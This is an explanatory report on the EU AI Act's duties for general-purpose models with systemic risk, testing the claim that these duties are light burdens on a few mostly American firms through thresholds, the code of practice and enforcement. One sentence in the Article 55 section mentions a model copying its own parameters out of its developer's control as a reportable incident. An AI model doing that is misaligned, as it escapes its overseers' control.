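# The claim that the EU's systemic-risk AI rules are light duties on a few firms

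## The EU's rules for the most capable AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and regulates them according to the harm they could do. The Act bans a few practices, puts heavy requirements on other uses, requires labels on some, and places no requirements on the rest. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, cites an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of all AI systems would fall into this last group.

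A separate part of the Act covers the models that those products are built on. A trained model becomes a system people can use only after someone adds other components, including at least a user interface, and one model can end up in many products that its developer did not help build. The Commission alone supervises these models, through a department called the AI Office. National authorities, which enforce most of the rules on systems, have only a supporting role.

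### Models, providers and systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream products, regardless of how its developer releases it. The definition excludes models that a developer is still using only for research or prototyping. The European Commission admits that the definition lists factors to weigh but gives firms no test to apply to their own models. Its guidelines therefore add a rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation.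 The rule can wrongly include or exclude a model, and the Commission allows exceptions in both cases.

The provider is the firm that develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market. So can selling a service in the EU that depends on the model, even if the firm never releases the model itself. An employer that buys chatbot licences for its staff is not a provider. A company that further trains another firm's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the further training used more than a third as much computing power as the original training, and it expects few companies to meet that test for now.

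In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, where those models have a significant impact on the EU market through their reach or through possible harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Which models qualify depends on what the best models can do at the time, so the class changes as the technology advances. A model enters the class if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once its training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations, or if the Commission designates it. Safeguards generally do not remove a model from the class because, on the Commission's reading, a well-protected model still presents systemic risk, though at an acceptable level.

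### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 sets the lower tier, which covers providers of all general-purpose models. They must write and maintain technical documentation of the model and its development, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rightsholders' notices reserving their rights. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before they put the model on the market there.

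Developers who release a model under a free and open licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

For those models Article 55 adds an upper tier of four duties, which the European Commission paraphrases closely. The provider must:

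- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and carry out and document adversarial testing, that is, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay";
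- ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Commission reads the third duty broadly enough to cover serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control. Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it, and allows two weeks to do so. Because firms allot computing power well before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate before the run begins whether the model will cross the threshold.

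Nearly all the key words in Article 55's four bullet points are standards rather than rules ("adequate", "state-of-the-art", "undue"), and a reader could reasonably take "assess and mitigate" to require either a memo or a department of two hundred people. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) says the Act leaves the practical meaning of that phrase unclear. Judging how heavy the upper tier's duties are therefore requires reading the document that fills in the details of Article 55.

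### The code of practice

The vagueness was deliberate. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) explains that when technology moves fast, specific rules go out of date before they apply, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office, though the brief disclaims any official standing. The EU usually handles this problem by having European standards bodies write detailed technical standards, but that can take years, and the duties were due to apply in August 2025. The Act therefore provides for codes of practice as a faster route. The relevant one is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025.

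Independent experts, rather than the Commission or the industry, formally led the drafting of the code. The AI Office launched the process in July 2024 and appointed thirteen of them as chairs and vice-chairs. Companies, academics, civil-society groups, rightsholders and member states commented on successive drafts. Prović puts the number of participants at over 1,000. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on the code, reports over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

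The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter supplies a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. Both address every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, counts twelve commitments in the code. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists one commitment each for transparency and copyright, which leaves ten for safety and security. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, found the code adequate as a way to demonstrate compliance.

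Signing the code is optional. A senior executive signs a form, there is no deadline, and the firm can withdraw at any time. A firm can also sign only part of the code. The European Commission's official page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter alone, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The AI Office is to review the code at least every two years, and if it revises the code, signatories are invited to sign the new version.

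A signatory may use the code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission (2025) commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, and promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other firms. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act. It must report to the AI Office what it has done instead and explain why that is enough, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with the code's. The Commission also warns that such firms may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

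The Commission says the code imposes no obligations and merely helps firms meet those they already have. That seems right as a matter of law, but in practice providers of models with systemic risk that refuse to sign the code would have a hard time ignoring it, because the gap analysis makes it a yardstick for them too. CSET drew the same inference, calling the code a useful signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from a firm that chooses its own way to comply.

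### Does signing create a presumption of conformity?

Accounts of the code differ on the legal effect of signing it. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the code offers a "presumption of conformity" and called this a strong incentive to sign. In EU product law, the phrase means that a product meeting the relevant standard is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption.

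The European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) grants a presumption of conformity to models that conform to harmonised standards, the technical standards whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal. The second paragraph of the European Union's *Article 55, EU AI Act* (2024) applies the same presumption to models with systemic risk. A firm that follows neither a harmonised standard nor an approved code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Following a code is thus one accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but it does not bring the presumption.

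The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, settled any remaining doubt about the codes' legal effect in July 2026. Its recital 41 says the codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and is not binding, but this one is consistent with the binding text. The same law removed a step that CSET had expected, in which the Commission would adopt the code through an implementing act, a legal instrument that could have given it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result.

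CSET's term was wrong, although its explanation of the term (regulators will assume that a firm which follows the code complies with the Act) is close to what the Commission has said it will do. A presumption in the Act would bind the AI Office until legislators repealed it. Signatories instead have a statement of enforcement policy, which the Commission could change itself, and the right to rely on the code as evidence. These provisions do not rule out a finding that a firm followed the code to the letter and still fell short of Article 55, though that would be awkward for the Commission, which has declared the code adequate.

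### When the duties apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to providers that place new models on the market. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include fines, began on 2 August 2026. Until then, it undertook to treat signatories that had not implemented everything as acting in good faith. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

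The European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the first and biggest stage of training) as the same model, even if the versions have different names. A release that looks new may therefore legally count as a model from before August 2025 and still qualify for the grace period. Outsiders will often be unable to tell, because this can depend on training details that companies do not publish.

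The Digital Omnibus delayed parts of the AI Act but did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or their dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Defenders of the upper tier have argued that it is a modest burden because it falls on a handful of firms, most of them American. They add that it largely restates what those firms had already promised, first to the White House in 2023 and then at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Their argument also assumes that the duties cost little to meet. This follows from the earlier promises only if keeping a promise under a regulator's supervision costs about the same as keeping it voluntarily.

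## Who called the rules light, and how the argument runs

The argument began as a dispute over timing. By the summer of 2025, the duties on general-purpose AI models were a few weeks from taking effect, and the code, due in early May, had still not appeared. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, blamed the delay partly on mounting criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. European businesses were also complaining, including two groups that wrote letters.

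### The two letters

On 30 June, 33 European startup founders and investors criticised the code as "incomplete" and "still being debated". They wrote that companies "cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form." Three days later, 46 chief executives calling themselves the European "AI Champions" asked for a two-year pause on both the duties for general-purpose models and the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the trade publication Verdict, the chief executives of Airbus and BNP Paribas were among those who urged Brussels to pause.

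An aircraft manufacturer and a bank mostly buy AI or build it into their products and services, so the high-risk rules probably worried them more than Article 55 did. Arthur Mensch, who also signed, had a more direct interest in the model duties because his French company, Mistral AI, develops large models.

The founders complained that nobody could yet tell what compliance involved. A company facing unfinished guidance a month before the deadline has that grievance no matter how many companies the strictest duties bind.

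### Caroli and Uuk's reply

Caroli and Uuk's reply came out in Tech Policy Press on 10 July, a few hours before the Commission published the code. Laura Caroli, by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had worked for a member of the European Parliament for ten years, on AI among other things. Risto Uuk headed EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and had taken part in drafting the code. Both supported the Act and wanted to stop a delay, which gave them a reason to present its duties as light.

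Much of their article answers the founders. They pointed out that the code was finished and that participants had seen an overview of the final text on 3 July. It was also optional, and companies had known the text and start date of the binding duties since at least June 2024. Fines were still a year away, and Caroli and Uuk expected regulators to talk to a company before investigating it.

That answers the complaint that the rules did not exist, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that they were not yet workable. A company that read Article 55 in June 2024 learned that it would need "adequate" cybersecurity, but had to wait until July 2025 for the final version of the code to learn what its drafters thought "adequate" meant.

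Caroli and Uuk make the light-burden claim in one paragraph near the end. They wrote that "only a handful of companies" would face the strictest rules. Many of these companies already followed the Seoul commitments and had published safety frameworks, their written policies on severe risks, before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Caroli and Uuk took this as "indicating progress toward AI Act compliance". They added that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, had accepted that the code largely matched the industry's best practices. They closed with the broader conclusion that "the rules reflect what many companies already do."

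The paragraph is more qualified than the conclusion. A company can make progress toward compliance without complying, and it can publish a framework without following it. "Many" also means that some of the handful may have done nothing. The rules would be new to such a developer, even if they closely matched what its competitors already do.

A second gap is that binding only a few firms doesn't make the duties light for each of them. If the strictest duties bind ten companies, the total cost to the European economy is probably small, and nearly every other business can ignore them, but the cost to each of the ten could still be enormous. The claim that the rules are light for the companies that have to follow them therefore depends entirely on the premise about existing practice.

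Caroli and Uuk also conceded that companies could do better on transparency and copyright. They thought any model provider could manage those duties and that companies mainly lacked the will. This makes the reassurance weakest for these duties, which belong to the Act's lower tier and apply to far more providers than the systemic-risk duties do.

Caroli and Uuk base their case only on the small number of companies bound by the rules and on the Seoul commitments. They never argue that the rules are tolerable because those companies are mostly American or had made the same promises in Washington. Their article doesn't mention the White House commitments, and American companies appear in it as critics of the code.

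Other supporters expected the code to change companies' habits as well as record them. A guest commentary two days later, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), predicted that the code would "likely shift frontier AI companies' practices toward safer ones". It can't do that if every company already does what it describes. The two views are compatible only if the code makes the habits of the more careful developers the standard for the rest. In that case, the burden is light for some of the handful of firms and considerable for others.

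### Where "5-15 companies" came from

A month later, Farrell and Emborg (2025) put a number on the handful, writing in an explainer on the code that the safety chapter applies to "currently a small group of 5-15 companies worldwide". Jimmy Farrell works on EU AI policy at the think tank Pour Demain, and Tekla Emborg is a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which runs the website that carried their explainer. The only source they give for the figure is a footnote reading "Safety and Security FAQ".

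The claim probably comes from a text by the people who drafted the chapter. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website that one of the vice-chairs built to make the code easier to read, hosts two FAQs and an explainer, all written by the chairs and vice-chairs. In a statement issued with the final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they drafted it "assuming only about 5-15 providers will be subject to the systemic risk obligations". They had repeatedly told the AI Office about this assumption.

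So the figure began as a planning assumption. The idea goes back at least to November 2024, when the chairs wrote in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they expected a small number of models with systemic risk and a small number of providers. They repeated this in March 2025 in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), adding that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm it. The drafters wrote "assuming" because the figure was a premise about whom the code was for, but Farrell and Emborg wrote "currently" and so presented it as a fact about the market.

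The range may well have been correct. Farrell and Emborg also report an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had models above the compute threshold, which is well inside the range. But they give no source for that estimate, and a range whose top is three times its bottom was likely to contain the true number.

The European Commission has been vaguer and more cautious. In questions and answers from late 2024, it said that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, "although this may also change over time". It estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, which helps explain why there were so few such companies. By July 2025, its answers on the final code referred to "a limited number of providers".

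The chairs took the possibility of change more seriously than most people who cited their number. In the first draft, they warned that the text might need significant changes if the number of providers grew, perhaps with extra tiers to keep the heaviest measures on the riskiest models. By July 2025, they were citing estimates that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to prevent this from widening the duties, for example by raising the threshold or giving companies a quick way to contest their classification.

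### The same premise, used to justify demanding rules

Caroli and Uuk inferred from the small number of companies that the duties were easy, but the chairs did not. The first draft had signatories recognise that many methods of assessing risk "come with significant workload and costs", and encouraged them to share evaluations and infrastructure. In the final chapter published by the European Commission, signatories accept that the work merits "significant investment of time and resources".

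The chairs also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, which is about seven to 20 officials per company if the rules cover 5 to 15 providers. The unit would not need that many people just to collect paperwork that companies would have produced anyway.

The drafters were willing to write demanding rules only because they expected them to apply to a few very well-funded developers, and they said they might have to rethink the text if others were caught as well. Caroli and Uuk used the same premise to reassure people. Both uses are legitimate, but the "5-15 companies" in the drafters' statement explains why the rules could be demanding and is not evidence that the burden is light.

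### How defenders used the argument

One use of the claim was to reassure small companies. When the European Commission announced the third draft, it said the safety section was relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models. The title of the chairs' explainer also refers to "the very small number of AI companies" with systemic-risk duties.

This was fair for the upper tier. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under Article 55, and one that trains a modest model of its own will normally have none either. But some of the worry was about the lower tier, and telling small firms that the safety chapter did not apply to them did not address it. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that linked to the chairs' explainer in its position paper on the third draft, objected that many concessions for small and medium-sized firms had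 disappeared from the copyright section. It also wanted the AI Office to look at the continuing costs of compliance for such firms.

The final safety chapter allows simplified compliance for smaller firms, which suggests that the drafters did not assume every provider in the upper tier would be large. Smaller firms can, for instance, put less detail into their model reports, in which providers describe a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office.

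The claim's second use was to deny that anyone needed a delay. This argument depends very little on the number of companies and much more on the premise about existing practice, because a company that already does what the law requires gains almost nothing from two extra years. Caroli and Uuk added that a delay would penalise the early movers who had prepared in good faith.

However, this argument starts to undermine itself if pressed too far. If the rules only restated what companies were already doing, postponing them would reduce public safety very little. A defender who insists on the original date has to believe that the law adds something to the companies' promises, such as a regulator who can check them or a minimum standard for companies that would otherwise do less. Caroli and Uuk's other reasons for keeping the date were legal certainty, investment, and surveys in which large majorities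 in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to go ahead. These reasons don't depend on the rules being light, and they may be the stronger part of the case.

The argument also gave companies a reason to sign. If most of the work was already under way, signing would require little extra and bring some advantages. The European Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 and told them that signatories would enjoy "increased trust" from the Commission and others. More concretely, Farrell and Emborg mention that the Commission may count a company's commitments under the code in its favour when it sets a fine. Caroli and Uuk warned that companies threatening not to sign would damage their standing with regulators.

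A company's signature on the code is weak evidence of what it thinks of the rules, as Mistral AI shows. In early July its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the letter asking for a two-year pause, and by mid-August the company was on the list of the code's signatories. Perhaps Mensch never found the duties very onerous. Caroli and Uuk suspected something of the kind, noting that three months before the letter he had said publicly that regulation was not Europe's problem. But a company can also dislike a law, fail to get it postponed, and then choose the cheapest way to comply. Mistral's signature is consistent with both explanations, and only the first would support the claim that the burden is light.

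### The British version

The idea of reserving strict rules for a few frontier developers is older than the code. EU negotiators agreed on a separate tier for the most capable models in December 2023. The British government had a similar idea that autumn, when it prepared *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* ahead of its summit at Bletchley Park. It presented the document as a possible menu for "a very small number of AI organisations at the cutting edge" and did not expect developers of less capable systems to follow all of it.

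A later British government proposed to turn such practices into law. In the UK Government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), a January paper on the cyber security of AI, the minister promised binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". The legislation would be "highly targeted" and build on the voluntary commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The government also expected it to help growth, because developers would know what the law required.

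Caroli and Uuk relied on the same two premises six months later, that the rules affect only a handful of companies and that they build on promises those companies have already made. The British government used these premises to argue for passing a law, whereas Caroli and Uuk were defending one that already existed. Britain does not seem to have passed such a law. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a comprehensive one. Without a text to examine, we can't tell whether the proposed duties would have been light. But the British case does show that a government can accept both premises and still not enact the rules.

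### What became of the pause

The chief executives got much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but no comparable delay for models. The Digital Omnibus delayed the main high-risk rules by 16 months, compared with the 24 the executives had asked for, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products by 12. The dates for the duties on models did not change, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office's powers to enforce those duties took effect on schedule.

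The calendar alone explains why the model duties, which bind a handful of companies, were not delayed. When Caroli and Uuk published their article in Tech Policy Press, the duties were 23 days from taking effect. Only an amendment to the Act could have moved the date, and the EU does not amend major laws in 23 days in July. Rules that bind many more companies were delayed, but that difference doesn't show that the light-burden claim won the argument over models.

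The omnibus is the better test, because legislators were already rewriting the timetable and could have postponed enforcement against model providers, but chose not to. They may have thought the duties light, or they may just as easily have noticed that model providers had a finished code to work from, while the technical standards for high-risk systems were still being prepared. Farrell and Emborg point out that European standards often take up to three years. On the second reading, the founders' complaint about unworkable rules influenced legislators more than the number of companies did.

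Worry about the models themselves could also explain why the rules stayed on time. When enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale". An official who believes that has reason to keep the rules on schedule even if they are expensive to follow.

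## Which firms the threshold covers, and how many are American

The AI Act places a firm in its stricter class based on the firm's models, usually on how much computation went into training them. It does not name the firms or limit how many there can be. The code's drafters assumed "5-15 companies", which was a guess at how many developers would train models above the computation threshold and offer them in Europe.

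### How a model enters the class

The 10^25 compute presumption is a proxy for the Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the definition shifts as models improve, but the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. As the most advanced models improve, the presumption therefore covers more and more models that the definition would exclude.

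A provider's notification to the Commission, due within two weeks, must include the estimated compute to two significant figures and the method used to calculate it. A firm whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use for the model's whole life, because later training can push the total over.

The provider can use the notification to argue that its model doesn't belong in the class. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the current text of the provision, allows this "exceptionally" and requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments". The provider can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture and size. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 that is a year behind the leading models would seem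 to have a decent case, while one at ten times the threshold would need exceptionally strong evidence that its capabilities are ordinary.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the duties. They apply from the moment the model meets the condition and continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. A small developer with an unremarkable model just above the threshold may therefore have to comply with all the duties for some time before the Commission lifts them.

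Designation works in the opposite direction. The Commission can put a model in the class even if its compute is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. According to a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's online copy of this part of the Act, they include:

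- the quality or size of the training data;
- the number of business users and end users;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its autonomy and scalability;
- the tools it can use.

In its FAQ, the European Commission adds that autonomy and tool use can be decisive, which matters for the models behind AI agents (systems that act on their own to carry out tasks). Because the Act covers equivalent "capabilities or an impact", a very widely used model could also qualify even if it is not among the most advanced. A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

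Under the AI Act, a model that matches the most capable ones counts as a systemic-risk model however little computation its training took. But the Commission does not expect the provider of a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations to notify it or comply with the safety duties unless it has designated the model. An unusually efficient developer can therefore catch up with the leaders and not face these duties until the Commission designates its model.

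### Estimating a model's compute

Providers can estimate training compute from their use of hardware or from the model's architecture. The usual approximation for language models is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

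Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4, for example, has 49 billion active parameters, so each training token requires about 6 × 49 billion, or 2.94 × 10^11, operations. At that rate, the model would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens. Determining whether it did requires the actual token count, either from Mistral or from someone with good evidence about its training.

A larger model reaches the threshold with far fewer training tokens. Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German trade-press article, cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so the formula implies nearly 16 trillion tokens. Mistral Large 4 would need more than twice as many tokens to reach about a quarter of the compute.

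The 34 trillion tokens don't all have to come from pre-training. As a general rule, the European Commission counts all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. It also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. A firm that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. A model that finishes pre-training somewhat below the threshold may therefore still cross it.

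Firms can leave some large uses of compute out of the total that is measured against the threshold. These include safety evaluations, experiments whose results they discard, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. In distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another, the developer can also leave out the compute that went into the parent model. A distilled model may therefore stay below the threshold even if it has acquired much of the ability of a parent far above it.

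The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. For a model of Mistral Large 4's size, 30% of the threshold is about 10 trillion tokens, so two engineers working in good faith could disagree about whether the same model exceeds the threshold.

### Firms that modify another firm's model

A company that further trains someone else's model can also take on the upper-tier duties. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the duties apply to the company if it meets the one-third test. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such an extensive change will alter the risks.

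On the Austrian estimate, a company modifying Llama 3 405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original training compute, to become the provider of the modified model. This exceeds the threshold for a model trained from scratch.

The test is easier to meet when the original developer doesn't disclose how much compute it used. If the modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the general threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is roughly a quarter of what the Llama example requires. Two companies could therefore do identical work on equally large models, and only the one whose supplier withheld the figure would enter the upper tier.

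Modification can also turn an ordinary model into a covered one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and another company modifies it using 3 × 10^24 more. The addition is more than a third of the original, so the second company becomes a provider. The Commission's rules count the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from, so the modified model would total 1.1 × 10^25 operations and fall under the presumption.

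The Commission thinks more companies may meet the test as they use more compute to adapt models. European firms could enter the class this way without building their own frontier model.

### Open-weight models and the EU market

An open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) gets no exemptions above the threshold. Meta would have the same upper-tier duties for Llama 3 405B as a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, although Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model in 2024.

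Open models below the threshold get lighter treatment only if their licence counts as free and open-source. The Commission does not accept a licence that forbids commercial use or requires special permission once a product has a certain number of users. Many models that people call open may fail this test, but that matters only for models below the threshold.

The duties also depend on whether a model reaches the EU market, and a free download can be enough. It doesn't matter where the developer is based, so long as it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity.

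A developer can also enter the EU market through a customer. If an American or Chinese firm supplies a model to a company outside Europe, and that company sells a product containing it in the EU, the developer normally becomes the provider. If the developer has excluded EU distribution "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company that brought the product to Europe becomes the provider instead.

This is an exception to the rule that a startup building on someone else's model has no Article 55 duties. A European startup that put such an excluded model into its product could become responsible for a model with systemic risk that it had no part in training. It would presumably struggle to evaluate the model or protect its parameters to the standard the law requires.

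### Counting models and counting firms

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computation goes into AI models, counted over 30 models at the scale of GPT-4 by June 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-4, generally regarded as the first model of that size, two years earlier. Farrell and Emborg estimated in the same summer that 11 providers were above the threshold. If both figures are about right, providers averaged roughly three models each.

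Neither figure is a count of what the law covers. Epoch's total is worldwide, so it can include models never offered in the EU. A list of releases may also show several names for what the Commission treats as one model. But outsiders can also miss some models, and they have to estimate the compute of those whose developers disclose little.

The light-burden claim is about firms, so it matters whether new covered models come from existing providers or new ones. A provider has to assess the risks of each model separately, but the European Commission lets it develop some safeguards once and apply them to all its models. OpenAI could therefore reuse many of its existing safeguards if it released five more covered models, whereas five new companies releasing one each would all have to build their own, and the strictest rules would no longer apply to only a handful of firms.

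The published forecasts, including the "hundreds" that the drafters cited, are mostly about models rather than firms. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. At three models per provider, 100 models would mean about 33 providers, more than twice the top of the drafters' range of "5-15 companies". That ratio could easily be wrong, since established developers may account for most of the growth. But the drafters' range would remain accurate only if the number of firms grew much more slowly than the number of models.

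An official list would settle much of the argument between defenders and critics of the rules over how many firms the threshold covers. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Article sets no date for the first list, and as of October 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published one. The Commission should have better information than anyone else, because providers have to notify it of these models.

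According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set concerned safety and security, and the Commission has not named its recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That figure is the closest thing to an official number since enforcement began, but publishing the summaries is a lower-tier duty, so the figure is easy to misread as a count of the firms covered by the systemic-risk threshold.

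Some news reports conflate the two tiers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says the Commission is reviewing replies from more than 30 companies on their safety and security measures. Mondaq's account is probably the better guide because it is more detailed and explains why those companies received a request. On that account, the figure of more than 30 is strong evidence of how many firms the lower tier covers but very weak evidence for the upper tier.

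### Are they mostly American?

Without an official list, the best available test is to check the likely firms. The drafters' statement published with the European Commission's safety chapter in July 2025 gave three examples of the most advanced models on the EU market: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies are American.

Two more American firms are strong candidates. Meta qualifies through Llama 3 405B if the Austrian estimate is even roughly right. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, which suggests it expected the upper tier to apply to it. Amazon and Microsoft may also qualify, but signing the code doesn't establish that either has a model above the threshold.

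Mistral is the obvious European candidate. A July 2025 Reuters report by Foo listed it with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies whose models the rules would cover. But the report covered both tiers, so it doesn't show that Mistral is in the upper one. Mistral's token counts would be better evidence.

It is harder to tell which Chinese developers are covered. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi have all released open-weight models, and a model that people in the EU can download from a public repository generally counts as being on the EU market. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing the Associated Press, names DeepSeek and OpenAI as firms that the AI Office's 38 additional staff would help monitor. Arab 48 reports that the Commission's August requests also went to Chinese companies, though it doesn't name them.

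The power to send these requests covers providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission evidently considers some Chinese firms to be providers on the EU market. The requests don't show that these firms are in the upper tier, because the Commission could ask DeepSeek or Alibaba about copyright whatever the size of their models. Showing that a particular Chinese firm owes the stricter duties would require a good compute estimate for a model it offers in the EU, or a designation by the Commission.

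The American share of the upper tier depends mainly on which of these firms it includes. If it consists of the five American candidates plus Mistral and DeepSeek, five of the seven are American. If it includes all five Chinese developers but not Amazon or Microsoft, the American share falls to five of eleven. Adding Amazon and Microsoft raises it to seven of thirteen.

"Mostly American" was a fair description of the companies people had in mind in 2025. It may still be right, but it is not a safe description of every firm the threshold covers. Defenders of the claim who use it should also explain why nationality matters, since the rules are no cheaper for an American firm to follow. At most, it means that European companies bear little of the direct cost.

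### Why the list of signatories is a poor guide

The list of firms that have signed the code can't replace the missing list of models, because it isn't a register of the upper tier. As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, plus xAI. Nine of the 22 are well-known American companies. These figures don't show that the upper tier has more firms than the drafters expected, or that most of those firms aren't American.

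Many signatories have no apparent connection with the upper tier. Fastweb is an Italian telecoms company, and Black Forest Labs is a German developer best known for models that generate images. A company that owes only the lower-tier duties on transparency and copyright can sign the code. The European Commission also allows providers without systemic-risk models to sign the safety chapter, so signing it doesn't prove that a firm is covered.

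The list also leaves out Meta and the five Chinese developers, which are probably covered. Staying off the list doesn't release them from any duty they have under the Act.

### The dispute over the threshold

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that whether the code makes sense depends largely on the threshold that determines whom it binds. He thought it reasonable to ask somewhat more of developers in the upper tier because only a few companies could afford to train models above the threshold. If the threshold came to cover many ordinary developers, that justification would weaken even if the code's text stayed the same.

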